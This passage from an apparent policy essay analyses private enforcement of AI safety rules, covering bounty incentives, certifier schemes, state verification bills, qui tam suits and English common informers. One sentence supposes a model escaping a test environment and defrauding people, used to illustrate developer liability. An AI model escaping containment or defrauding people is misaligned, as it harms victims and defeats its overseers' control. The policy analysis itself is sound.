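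Friedman's rule also doesn't solve the large-harm problem. The enforcer's revenue approaches zero as *q* approaches 1. The enforcer breaks even at *q* = 0.75, and if a court demanded more deterrence than that, nobody would be willing to enforce.

The court must also know what share of violators escape, and enforcers would have an incentive to exaggerate it. An enforcer that catches half of all violators could double the fine by persuading the court that it catches only a quarter. A court might estimate the true share from thousands of parking offences, but it would struggle to do so from two or three cases against AI developers.

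### Ways to earn more convictions

The models so far assume that everyone convicted is guilty. Landes and Posner drop that assumption and ask how an enforcer paid per conviction might get more convictions. It could fabricate an offence, accuse an innocent person of a real one, or encourage someone to commit a crime and then report it. An enforcer that learned of a planned crime could also wait until the offender had carried it out, because a completed offence usually carries a larger penalty than an attempt.

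People responded to animal bounties in similar ways. Landes and Posner cite an 1896 government report on bounties for coyotes and other pests, which found that some people had bred the animals and others had handed in a dog's ear as a coyote's.

England had the same trouble when it paid large rewards for convicting serious criminals, as Friedman (1995) describes in *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century*. Critics alleged that reward-seekers framed people for crimes that had never happened. In one entrapment case, the prosecutors who had set up the offence stood to gain £120. The rewards also damaged honest prosecutions, because jurors knew that witnesses expected a share and gave less weight to their testimony. England largely abandoned the system in the early 1750s.

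Landes and Posner expected fabrication and false accusation to be uncommon, because a true claim is usually cheaper to prove than a false one. Their reasoning is reassuring for large AI developers, which can afford a good defence. An enforcer that relied on a developer's own published documents would also find it hard to invent a violation, though it could still argue for a doubtful reading of an unclear passage. Entrapment is already a defence to criminal charges, and legislators could extend it to cases brought by private enforcers.

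The temptation to wait for a violation, which Hanson's hunters would also face, is more worrying for a safety rule because the rule exists to prevent the harm. An enforcer that learned of a plan to release a model without a required safeguard might earn nothing by warning the developer. Landes and Posner answer that a rival might bring the case first, but a rival can do that only after the violation. Competition therefore gives the enforcer a reason to act quickly once the model is out, but not to warn the developer beforehand. A legislature could reduce the incentive to wait by paying as much for proof of a planned violation as for proof of a completed one.

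If the government tries to reduce overenforcement by taxing enforcers or paying them only a share of the fines, it brings back the motive for secret settlements. Landes and Posner point out that this weakens Becker and Stigler's main argument for private enforcement. Lawyers for large groups of consumers face a similar temptation because they receive only a fraction of the damages. They may accept a poor settlement for their clients in return for a generous fee.

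Friedman defends private settlements in eighteenth-century England. Victims brought most prosecutions at their own expense, and he suggests that many did so hoping the accused would pay them to drop the case. Such a payment punished the criminal, compensated the victim and rewarded the victim for prosecuting. There is little evidence that many victims prosecuted for this reason. In one set of Essex cases, only 28 of 227 prosecutors failed to bring the indictment they had promised. Friedman accepts this as evidence against his suggestion, although the figure leaves out anyone who took money before filing charges. Secret settlements also work less well for AI safety than for theft. A settlement may punish the developer, but the public would not learn of the danger, and the developer might go on skipping a required safety test.

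Offenders can also turn themselves in and collect their own fines. In an example from Landes and Posner, a thief steals $10 at a time and faces a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $1,000 fine, so each theft has an expected fine of $10. If the thief can tell when an enforcer is getting close and confess first, he collects the fine as a reward and loses only the $10 he must return, so the expected cost of each theft falls to ten cents. Barring offenders from collecting would not solve this, because a thief could hire someone else to report him. Friedman cites an allegation that English poachers had a friend inform on them before the gamekeepers could, collect the £5 fine, and hand it back in the alehouse. A developer could similarly encourage a friendly watchdog to bring a case before a hostile one did.

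### Whether public enforcers do better

In their theorem, Landes and Posner compare private firms with an ideal public agency. They say that choosing between private and public enforcement would require a comparison with real agencies, and they do not conclude that governments should take over all enforcement.

They also doubted that private enforcers would commit more abuses. Courts developed the rules against entrapment and against hiding evidence that favours the accused to restrain public police and prosecutors. A salaried prosecutor may care more about deterrence than an enforcer paid by the case, but Landes had earlier found that much of prosecutors' behaviour made sense if they were trying to win as many serious convictions as possible. A private enforcer also loses its own money when a case fails, which should make it more careful about weak cases. Private enforcement would probably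 produce more honest mistakes, because there would be more cases, but each mistake would cost the innocent defendant less, because the best fine is lower.

English history partly supports their doubts. Professional police began to replace private thief-takers in the nineteenth century, but Friedman notes that an entrapment scandal in 1816 involved paid officers, including one of the Bow Street Runners, the small force on which London later modelled its police. Juries came to distrust police testimony for the same reason they had distrusted private witnesses. However, the officers in the scandal could still earn rewards for convictions, so it is better evidence against rewarding convictions than against public enforcement in general.

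Public agencies can leave a violation alone, which is an advantage over private firms. Landes and Posner argue that legislatures almost always write laws that forbid more than they intended, because precise rules are hard to draft and leave loopholes. Police ignore trivial traffic offences, and building inspectors overlook outdated requirements. A profit-seeking enforcer would pursue any violation whose fine exceeded the cost of the case. If a developer published a change to its safety framework one day after SB 53's deadline, it would have broken the law, and the enforcer could prove it from the developer's own website. A private enforcer might prefer that case to a long investigation of a test that the developer had secretly skipped. Making losing enforcers pay the defendant's costs would not change this preference, since the enforcer would win.

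Officials can abuse the power to ignore violations by sparing their friends and punishing their opponents. Landes and Posner mention then-recent disclosures that the US government had sometimes enforced tax law more harshly against opponents of the party in power. A private enforcer that wanted only money would pursue every profitable violator regardless of politics. Landes and Posner suggest that an agency could interpret the law before private enforcers could act, or that courts could refuse to apply it in foolish ways. Either would block trivial cases, but public officials would again be deciding which violations mattered.

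## The case for private enforcement under public control

Under the middle position, private parties would find violations and build cases, but public bodies would decide whether a case goes ahead, how much the enforcer earns, and whether the accused broke the rule. This arrangement reflects both Becker and Stigler's point that people look harder for violations when they gain from finding them and Landes and Posner's point that the size of a fine is a poor guide to how much policing a rule needs.

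### Four premises

The position assumes that private parties are better than officials at finding things out. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governments are slow to adopt new technology and often underfund their own agencies. His example is the US Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Democrats and Republicans both support the controls, but Congress has not given the bureau enough money to enforce them properly, and the bureau uses outdated computer systems.

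Supporters of public enforcement can reply that governments are able to hire experts when they try. Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited capable staff. Officials can also force a company to hand over documents, which an outside watchdog cannot. Private parties therefore have an advantage mainly when the evidence is public or an insider brings it to them.

The next premise is that a public authority should be able to stop a case, because a profit-seeking enforcer would sue over trivial violations, such as a safety framework published one day late. Those who favour private enforcement object that officials may also stop good cases. A government that wants its AI companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals has a reason to protect them. Those who favour public enforcement ask why an agency with enough experts to judge a case should not bring the case itself.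 The usual answer is that checking evidence takes less work than finding it. The worry about favouritism is harder to answer, but a law could require officials to give written reasons for stopping a case and let a judge review them.

The authority should also set the enforcer's payment separately from the fine, since a fine that deters violators may attract too many or too few enforcers. But Garoupa and Klerman found that bribery becomes profitable when the reward is smaller than the fine. The authority must also predict how enforcers will respond to a given payment, and it would learn very little about that from two or three AI cases a year.

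Finally, somebody with no stake in the fine should judge the outcome. Hardly anyone disputes this in principle, but Ball doubts that judges and juries have the expertise to set standards for AI, and he fears that a single bad ruling could delay American developers by months. He is writing about tort suits, in which a court decides what counts as reasonable care. His objection has less force when a court decides only whether a developer followed its own published framework, although the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended partly on a technical question about the model's autonomy.

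### Five public controls

The most powerful control is a government right to take over or dismiss a case, as under the False Claims Act, the main American qui tam law. The private enforcer files its claim in secret and gives officials its evidence. The officials investigate, then run the case themselves, let the enforcer continue, or ask the court to end it.

This control can stop trivial cases, but it makes the enforcer's income less certain. Suppose an investigation costs $500,000 and has an even chance of earning the enforcer $2.5 million. It would bring in $1.25 million on average, so the enforcer would start it. If officials dismissed two out of three such cases, the average would fall to about $420,000 and the enforcer would not start it.

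A capped share gives the enforcer a fraction of the fine and the public the rest. In Polinsky's example, this has the same effect on competing enforcers as a separate bounty, so a share of about 45% is again ideal for the moderate harm. A share of 30% would cut detection to 17%. For the large harm, where these enforcers caught too few violators even with the whole fine, a 30% share would raise the net loss from 0.47 to 1.22. A cap therefore suits minor rules that would otherwise attract too much policing. For rules meant to prevent catastrophes, it would reduce enforcement that is already too low, unless the government adds its own money.

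A notice rule requires private enforcers to warn the violator and the authorities, then wait before suing. The US Clean Water Act, for example, makes most private plaintiffs wait 60 days. During that time, the company can fix the problem and the agency can bring its own case. This works well for a missing safety report but badly when a developer has released a dangerous model's weights, because people can copy them within hours and nobody can recall them. Notice also discourages enforcers from looking for violations if they earn nothing when the company corrects one in time, so a law could pay them a smaller reward in that case.

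Court approval of settlements is a check on deals that benefit the enforcer and the company at the public's expense. A judge can reject a settlement in which the company pays but leaves a required safety test undone. Because both sides want approval by then, the judge may hear no criticism unless an agency or an outside group can object. The judge also never sees deals made before a case is filed. To stop companies from paying enforcers not to file, a legislature would have to ban private settlements of unfiled claims.

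With licensing, the authority decides who may enforce. It can require expertise, inspect the enforcer's accounts and revoke the licence for misconduct. This keeps out people who would file baseless claims in the hope of a quick settlement. But if the authority licenses only a few bodies, a violator needs to bribe fewer people. If it licenses only one, Polinsky's result applies, and a body paid per conviction will deter too few of the most harmful violations.

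### Ball's licensed certifiers

Detailed proposals for AI have relied mainly on licensing. Dean Ball wrote one of them while he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI, and at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours markets.

Under his scheme, a legislature creates a commission of officials and outside experts. A federal commission might include the directors of the national standards institute and the White House science office. The commission licenses several private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which then audits the developer every year. The certificate covers the whole company rather than a single model, because developers update their models almost weekly.

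Certification would protect a developer from tort claims over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Ball compares AI with the telephone network, since people defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company. The developer would remain liable for its own conduct, so if a model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue. A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection.

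A victim of misuse therefore could not sue a certified developer for ordinary carelessness, which only the certifier could penalize. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, the developer might have no protection, or a court might presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Removing the protection for large harms would preserve the threat of lawsuits over the worst events.

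Because certifiers compete for clients, one might attract developers by being lenient. Ball's main safeguard is collective punishment. The commission audits each certifier periodically and can revoke its licence for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations. All of that certifier's clients then lose their protection. If a lax certifier lets one developer cause a major harm, a careful developer with the same certifier can lose its protection too, so both have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. Ball also suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

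The threat of revocation is probably weaker than it looks. One developer can't easily see how strictly a certifier treats another. Because there are so few frontier developers, revoking one certifier's licence might remove protection from half the industry, so a commission would hesitate to do it. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" meant for serious misconduct, which suggests that a moderately lax certifier could keep its licence. The commission could give careful clients a few months to find a new certifier, but that would give them less reason to avoid a lax one.

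The scheme includes no fines. A developer that fails an audit loses its certificate but can keep operating, so the penalty is only as large as the lawsuits it expects to face.

### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his scheme from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) and the longer *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when the first paper appeared and later co-founded Anthropic, so a law based on their plan would regulate his own company.

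In Hadfield and Clark's version, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators whose methods achieve it. Every company covered by the law must buy the services of one of these regulators, but may switch to another. Hadfield and Clark expect the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, since each must meet the government's standard to keep its licence. They also hope this market will draw investors and engineers into inventing better ways to monitor AI.

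In the proposal's example, which concerns biological weapons, the government announces a date by which frontier developers must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts then decides which companies' tests justify "high confidence" that determined attackers could not use a model to help produce dangerous toxins. The group reviews the testing companies regularly and makes its criteria more specific as it learns.

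This would be easier for self-driving cars, because a government can count the accidents under each regulator. Nobody can measure success at preventing catastrophes that way, because a lax regulator and a strict one might both have clean records for years. The experts would have to judge the regulators' tests instead. The government would then need much of the technical knowledge the scheme was supposed to supply, and Hadfield and Clark accept that it would still have to recruit some experts.

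They also accept that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and cite two failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies judged the safety of investments without formal government oversight, and the law protected them from liability for their mistakes. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to check the work. Clark and Hadfield's earlier paper gives more hopeful examples, including private certifiers of medical devices and approved regulators of British lawyers.

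Hadfield and Clark argue, in part, that a government could more easily supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies. That advantage disappears with frontier AI, where there might be as many regulators as developers. They concede that two or three companies would be too few to support a competitive market.

Of the main proposals for regulating AI, regulatory markets come closest to a fine-financed enforcer, because the government could authorize private regulators to collect fines. But a company that can switch regulators may leave one that fines it. Even a regulator that kept the fines would have to weigh each one against the future fees it would lose if the client left.

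### Bills for independent verification organizations

American state legislators have turned these ideas into bills, which usually call the private body an independent verification organization. California's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's scheme. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the early version would have given civil immunity for harm caused by AI models that a private body had certified. The Attorney General would have chosen the certifiers.

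The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 is much weaker. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating verifiers and suspending or removing them. No developer has to hire one. The law drops the immunity, and in a lawsuit an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the result. Developers therefore have less reason to volunteer, but victims keep the right to sue.

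Newsom signed a companion law the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must join a public register from 2029 and meet independence standards. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that they would add to a patchwork of standards.

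The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced in the 2025–2026 session, would offer a stronger reward. If a verified model caused an injury of the kind its verifier was licensed to assess, a court would presume that the developer was not liable, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence to rebut that presumption. The bill would also be harsher on verifiers than Ball's scheme. If a model caused material harm of the kind its verifier was supposed to prevent, the Attorney General would have to revoke the verifier's licence, unless the public interest justified giving the verifier a chance to correct the problem. A verifier could therefore lose its licence through bad luck, but it could not use careful paperwork to excuse a poor record.

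Other states are experimenting with the idea. Virginia's governor signed a law in April 2026 that orders a study of it, according to Fathom (2026). In May, Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot programme with up to five verifiers. Fathom says that companies that pass verification will gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. In July, Illinois's governor signed a law that goes further by requiring annual outside audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

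### Fees instead of fines

| Design | Must developers take part? | What a developer gains by passing | Who pays the private body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's certifiers | No | Protection from tort claims over customers' misuse | Not fixed; Ball expects ample private money and notes philanthropists' interest |
| Regulatory markets | Yes | It meets its legal duty | The companies it regulates, through fees; it might also collect fines |
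| Ohio's H. B. No. 628, as introduced | No | A presumption against liability | Not fixed; applicants must disclose their funding |
| California's SB 813, as enacted | No | Evidence that it may use in court | The developer may pay, at market rates |

A body paid by fees can deter every violation and still pay its staff, which solves the problem Polinsky found with large harms. It also has no reason to invent offences or wait for a developer to commit one. But it needs clients, and it may lose them if it is strict.

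Suppose a certifier has five clients that each pay $2 million a year, and one of them fails its audit. If the certifier reports the failure, the client moves to a more lenient rival and the certifier keeps $8 million. If it hides the failure, it keeps all $10 million unless the government finds out and revokes its licence. With *r* as the chance of that happening, hiding the failure pays when

$10 million × (1 − *r*) > $8 million

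The government must therefore catch lax certifiers at least 20% of the time to make honesty as profitable as laxity. If the certifier has only two clients, the minimum rises to 50%. With *n* equal clients it is 1/*n*, so private certification needs the closest supervision in industries with very few companies.

SB 813 bars verifiers from accepting terms that tie any payment to the result of the assessment. This rules out a bonus for passing, but a disappointed developer can still hire another verifier the following year, which tempts verifiers to be lenient. Auditors in other industries face the same temptation when their clients choose and pay them. A government could remove it by assigning a verifier to each developer and paying all verifiers from a levy on the industry.

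Fees also don't reward outsiders who find violations. Ball's scheme, regulatory markets and SB 813 all rely on inspectors whom the developer hires or agrees to admit. None of the three would pay a group like the Midas Project for proving that a developer had broken its own safety framework.

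## Qui tam suits and the government's power to stop them

Under the US False Claims Act, anyone who discovers that a company has cheated the federal government can sue in the government's name and keep part of the recovery. Such qui tam suits were once common. People could use them to enforce "almost every" penal statute, according to the federal appeals court ruling *United States ex rel. CIMZNHCA, LLC v. UCB, Inc* (Seventh Circuit, 2020). Congress passed the Act in 1863, after investigations found that military contractors had billed the government for worthless or nonexistent goods. It weakened the Act during the Second World War and strengthened it in 1986.

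Grassley (2026), the senator behind the 1986 amendments, argues in *The False Claims Act Works* that public enforcement had failed without private help. He cites a 1981 report which found that the Justice Department had taken civil action in only 28 of 393 fraud cases that other agencies referred to it. Many of the other 365 may have been weak, but a department that acts on 7% of referrals probably leaves some good cases for private enforcers.

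### From sealed complaint to payment

The person or company that brings a qui tam suit, called the relator, files the complaint under seal so that the government can investigate before the defendant learns of it. The Justice Department has 60 days, or longer if a court allows it, to decide whether to intervene and take over the case or leave it to the relator. Either way, the department can seek dismissal, even if the relator objects.

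A defendant that loses pays three times what the government lost, plus penalties. The relator typically receives between 15% and 30% of the recovery. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* explains that the maximum is 30% when the government declines the case and lower when it intervenes. A company that overbilled the government by $10 million would owe $30 million before penalties, of which the relator would receive between $4.5 million and $9 million.

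A relator may drop the suit only if the court and the Attorney General agree in writing and give their reasons. This makes it hard for a defendant to pay a relator to drop it.

Only the first relator to file over a particular fraud can sue. This rule prevents copycat suits, but it encourages relators to file before their evidence is complete, the kind of race Landes and Posner predicted. Another rule, the public disclosure bar, blocks suits based on information already public unless the relator was its original source. If an AI safety law copied that rule, a watchdog that found a violation by reading a developer's published safety report might be unable to sue.

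### Recoveries and relators' awards

Settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025, the highest total for any year, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Relators filed 1,297 new suits, up from 980 the year before, and the department opened 401 investigations of its own.

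| Fiscal 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All settlements and judgments under the Act | Over $6.8 billion |
| Qui tam cases | $5.34 billion |
| Qui tam cases that the department declined | $2.29 billion |
| Relators' total awards | About $330 million |

The amounts for declined cases and relators' awards come from *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, an analysis by TAF Coalition, which promotes whistleblower suits. Relators received only about 6% of qui tam recoveries, far below the usual minimum of 15%. TAF Coalition attributes the gap to large judgments that were still on appeal and had not yet been paid. The largest were $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, and $290 million against CVS Caremark. Together they made up more than 80% of the total for declined cases.

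Excluding them raises the relators' share only to about 10%, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026) suggests that other awards may not have been final, or that some of the money came from claims the relators had not made.

Figures for fiscal 2026 are incomplete, but the department had received more than 780 new suits by the end of April, which put it on course for another record. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists settlements and judgments worth more than $1.8 billion from the first half of the calendar year. About $550 million of that came from one case over unpaid customs duties.

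### Insiders and data miners

Relators receive a percentage of the recovery, so they earn more by exposing a large fraud than a small one. This can make long and difficult cases worthwhile, as it did for Michael Bawduniak, the Biogen whistleblower. More than $5.7 billion of the fiscal 2025 total involved health care, where fraud can waste money and lead to unnecessary or harmful treatment.

However, the reward depends on the government's financial loss, not on how dangerous the violation was. A company that endangered millions of people would pay nothing under the Act unless it had also made a false claim for government money or avoided a payment it owed the government. A bounty for AI safety violations would need another measure of seriousness, especially for violations that have not yet caused harm.

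Many relators are now outsiders. Data miners, who search public data for signs of fraud, have filed more than 45% of qui tam complaints since fiscal 2024, according to the Justice Department's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*. Paul Perkins, a former department official, attributes part of the growth in suits to relators' use of AI and data analysis, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026).

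When searching becomes cheaper, smaller violations become worth pursuing. The department says that in recent years it has pursued and recovered money in about 22% of all qui tam suits. This figure leaves out suits that relators won after the department declined them, but it gives a rough idea of a relator's chances. A data miner with a 22% chance of success and a 20% share would receive, on average, 4.4% of the amount at stake. If each suit cost $100,000, the data miner would need a potential recovery of about $2.3 million to break even. If AI reduced the cost to $10,000, about $230,000 would be enough.

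For example, the Small Business Administration published data on companies that received emergency loans during the COVID-19 pandemic, and data miners used it to look for ineligible borrowers. The Justice Department counts about 840 settlements and judgments over the agency's pandemic programmes, worth more than $850 million, or about $1 million each. With the chances assumed above, a data miner would lose money on a case of that size if it spent $100,000 on it, but would profit if it spent $10,000.

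TAF Coalition's figures also suggest that the newest suits are not concentrated on the largest frauds. Almost all the growth in filings in fiscal 2025 came from outside health care and defence. Qui tam cases outside those two fields recovered only $306 million that year, although some of the new suits may recover more later.

More than three quarters of the 840 pandemic results came from cases the department had started itself. The department infers from this that data miners' suits succeed less often. It may be right, but it does not say how many suits each side filed, so the figures don't show either side's success rate. Its lawyers also had detailed loan records that data miners could not see. The remaining cases, perhaps 200, may include frauds the department would otherwise have missed.

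### The FOCUS initiative

On April 30, 2026, the Justice Department launched Fraud Oversight through Careful Use of Statistics, or FOCUS, to identify the most capable data miners. *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* invites them to meet the department's fraud lawyers and explain how they find cases and check their results. The meetings are optional, but the department will give priority to those who investigate carefully before filing.

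The department advises data miners to consider innocent explanations for what they find and to learn the rules of the programme involved. It also says they should be able to explain why the evidence suggests both that a claim was false and that the company knew it. Knowledge is difficult for an outsider to establish, because loan data may show that a company had too many employees to qualify but rarely shows whether it misunderstood the rules or lied.

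FOCUS works somewhat like an informal licence. Anyone may still file a suit, but data miners who impress the department can expect more cooperation. Gibson Dunn notes that this cooperation matters because the public disclosure bar gives data miners a strong reason to seek the department's intervention. It adds that FOCUS does not address the investors who increasingly fund data miners, and that the department might favour relators with the most money and the best technology.

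In May 2026 the department introduced a faster review for suits over benefit programmes that states run with federal money. The department aims to decide within 60 days, and within 120 at most, whether to let the relator proceed, to investigate further or to seek dismissal. It is more likely to let the relator proceed if the scheme is simple, the evidence supports the allegations and the likely damages are below $10 million. This would free more government investigators for complicated cases.

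### A company formed to file suits

The National Health Care Analysis Group was an attempt to make a business out of qui tam suits. Its founder, a New Jersey lawyer, searched billing data from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, for signs of fraud. He started the group with backing from a Wall Street investor (Crawford, Brennan and Harrison, 2019, *Limits Of DOJ's Qui Tam Dismissal Authority Are Unsettled*). The company behind it, Venari Partners, created eleven subsidiaries, each to bring a single suit.

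In 2016 and 2017 the group sued 38 defendants, mostly in the drug industry. It alleged that they had given doctors illegal kickbacks by providing free nurses to teach patients about their medicines and free help with insurance paperwork. A bill to a federal health programme counts as a false claim if it results from an illegal kickback, so a court that accepted the group's argument could have treated a very large number of ordinary prescriptions as fraudulent.

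To find witnesses, the group built a database of about 70,000 health care workers. According to the government, it offered to pay them for interviews and told them it was researching how well the drug industry's spending on nurse educators worked. It did not tell them that it would use their answers in lawsuits. The complaints then presented the interviewees as cooperating witnesses against their own employers.

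The department's civil fraud lawyers spent more than 1,500 hours on the eleven complaints. In December 2018 the department asked courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that the cases were too weak to justify the cost and that patients benefited from the services. Federal health officials had already advised companies that basic product support, such as a telephone helpline or instructions for storing a medicine, was not a kickback.

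By December 2019, the group had withdrawn three of the eleven suits and courts had dismissed seven, according to Arnold & Porter's *Granston Motions Prove to be Effective Tools Against Professional Relator* (2019). In the remaining case, the judge refused to dismiss, finding that the department had not adequately examined that suit and that the government's arguments showed "animus towards the relator". In 2020 the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision and ordered the judge to dismiss the suit.

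These dismissals do not prove the allegations were false, because judges gave great weight to the department's view of whether the suits were worthwhile. But the suits fit Landes and Posner's warning about laws that forbid more than legislators intended. A profit-seeking enforcer applied a broad rule to conduct that the responsible agency considered useful. An enforcer of AI safety rules could similarly base many suits on one doubtful reading of a common phrase in developers' safety frameworks.

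### Whether repeat relators bring weaker cases

*Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom 2012) examined a much larger set of cases, more than 4,000 qui tam suits from 1986 to 2011, and found a better record for relators who file repeatedly. They won less often than one-time relators but recovered substantially more when they did win. Law firms that specialized in representing relators won more often than less experienced firms and exposed larger frauds. Repeat relators filed nearly a fifth of all suits, according to Stanford Law School's *David Freemon Engstrom on Qui Tam*.

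A low success rate can therefore be misleading. If one relator wins a fifth of its suits and recovers $20 million from each win, it brings in an average of $4 million per suit. Another that wins two fifths and recovers $5 million from each win averages only $2 million. The first relator also loses more often, though, which burdens innocent defendants and the officials who must review its complaints.

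Engstrom's data end in 2011, before AI made it so easy to search public records. Repeat relators at that time probably had to choose their cases more carefully than some data miners do now, so his results may not apply to those data miners.

Tushnet (2012), in *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs*, notes that business competitors in Engstrom's study often won their qui tam suits but recovered little. Engstrom suggests that they may have been using the suits as part of wider business disputes. AI developers have the expertise to recognize each other's violations, but if they could collect bounties, some might sue mainly to slow a rival down.

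### When the government ends a case

The department's present power to dismiss dates from 1986, but for decades it used this power in fewer than 1% of cases. In January 2018 an internal document known as the Granston memo encouraged the department's lawyers to seek dismissal more often. They were to consider it when, for example, a suit was frivolous, would cost the government more than it recovered, interfered with an agency's policies or would give the relator an undeserved windfall. The department announced that at least 30 cases ended this way over the next 18 months.

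The number then fell to about six a year under the Biden administration. By January 2026 the second Trump administration had already used the power 25 times, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities, Reinforces (c)(2)(a) Dismissal Authority* (2026). A senior department official said the most likely targets were suits without merit and suits over matters already public or under investigation. Even 25 dismissals would equal less than 2% of the number of suits relators filed in fiscal 2025.

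The department revised its manual in September 2026 to encourage more dismissals. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Rewrites the Rules on Whistleblower Suits* (2026) reports that the department's lawyers must now consider dismissal whenever they decline to take over a case, and reconsider it as the case goes on. Defendants can also ask the department to end a suit. Perkins, who helped oversee the changes, expects the department to use its power "more aggressively". Law360's *FCA Bar Debates Impact Of Updated Justice Manual* reports that other lawyers disagree about how much will change in practice.

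### What the veto adds and what it costs

The veto protects companies from suits that follow the wording of a law but conflict with its purpose. A court might eventually reject such a suit, but the defendant would have to pay for its defence until then. The department can also compare similar complaints from around the country, as it did with the eleven from the National Health Care Analysis Group, while each judge sees only one or two.

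This protection takes a lot of work. The department spent an average of about 136 hours on each of the group's complaints, although they were nearly identical. At that rate, reviewing 1,297 new suits would take about 177,000 hours a year, the work of nearly 100 full-time lawyers. The national civil fraud office has just over 150 lawyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). But many complaints need less attention than these did, and federal prosecutors around the country share the work. An AI safety agency would probably receive far fewer complaints, but it would need people who could judge technical evidence about models.

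The department can also decline a case that later succeeds. It declined the suit against Janssen, and the relators won the largest jury verdict in the Act's history. If the department had also dismissed the suit, there would have been no verdict. Janssen has appealed, partly on the ground that qui tam suits are unconstitutional, so the relators may still lose. Even so, the case is a good reason to treat a refusal to intervene as weak evidence that a suit lacks merit.

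Officials may decide for reasons other than a suit's merit. Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, studied the department's decisions in some 4,000 suits and found little support for claims of partisan bias. Merit mattered, but so did the department's limited resources and the defendant's identity and corporate power. This is worrying for AI because the defendants would include some of the most powerful companies in the world.

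An administration can also use the Act for its own political aims. The Trump administration has brought claims against companies over diversity programmes that it considers discriminatory. In September 2026 the consulting company Accenture agreed to pay $25 million to settle such allegations, without admitting wrongdoing. A government veto over AI cases would carry the same risk of favouritism.

Court review does little to prevent this. The Act entitles a relator to a hearing before dismissal, but only one judge refused to dismiss any of the National Health Care Analysis Group's suits, and an appeals court reversed that decision. Bureaucracy Times adds that in 2023 the Supreme Court approved broad use of the dismissal power. If legislators wanted courts to check dismissals more strictly in AI cases, they would have to list the acceptable grounds for dismissal and require officials to support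 them with evidence.

They could also set a deadline for officials to dismiss a suit. Under the department's new policy, a relator may spend years on a case that officials initially left alone and then lose it to a late dismissal. That risk most discourages long investigations, which may be needed to prove hidden safety violations. A deadline would make private enforcers more willing to take on such cases, but officials could not stop a suit whose flaws appeared after the deadline.

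## Bounty laws that let anyone enforce

Some laws let anyone sue over a violation and give officials little or no power to stop the case, unlike the False Claims Act, which lets the government end a qui tam suit. England relied on such laws for centuries before Parliament abolished the practice in 1951. California adopted one for toxic chemicals in 1986, and about 40 private enforcers now use it to bring thousands of claims a year.

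### England's common informers

A common informer was a private person who had not been harmed but could sue for a statutory penalty and keep some or all of it. The Congressional Research Service traces the idea to 695, when King Wihtred of Kent promised anyone who reported Sabbath work half the fine. Medieval England had no police or inspectors, so Parliament later used informers to enforce all kinds of rules. Lionel Heald, who sponsored the bill to abolish the practice, gave the House of Commons the example of a 1328 statute on fairs and markets (Hansard, 1951). It had failed, probably because nobody reported violations in the countryside, so a later act offered informers part of the penalty.

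People came to hate informers. Under Elizabeth I, Parliament passed several acts to restrain them, one of which allowed corporal punishment. The jurist Edward Coke called the informer a "viperous vermin" who impoverished the poor for private gain. But even Coke did not propose abolishing the practice, which declined only in the nineteenth century.

Secret settlements were a large part of the problem. Heald described a recent informer who did not care what people did on Sundays but saw a way to make money from the old Sunday observance laws. By his own account in the press, he persuaded people to pay him every year not to inform on them, in some cases as much as £250 or £300, which in effect let them buy permission to break the law.

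Officials also could not spare people who had done little wrong. In the House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1951), Viscount Simon recalled a Member of Parliament who had to pay an informer £13,000 over a contract his firm had signed, although he had not meant to break any rule. Simon explained that the Crown could give up its own share of a penalty but not the informer's.

Beck argues in *The False Claims Act and the English Eradication* that these problems arise because an informer's financial interest often differs from the public's, and that no reform could remove this conflict. Simon, however, thought informers had been useful before England had proper police, and might be useful wherever the authorities refused to prosecute certain people out of "favouritism or fear". That exception could apply to AI if a government shielded its leading developers.

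### How Proposition 65 works

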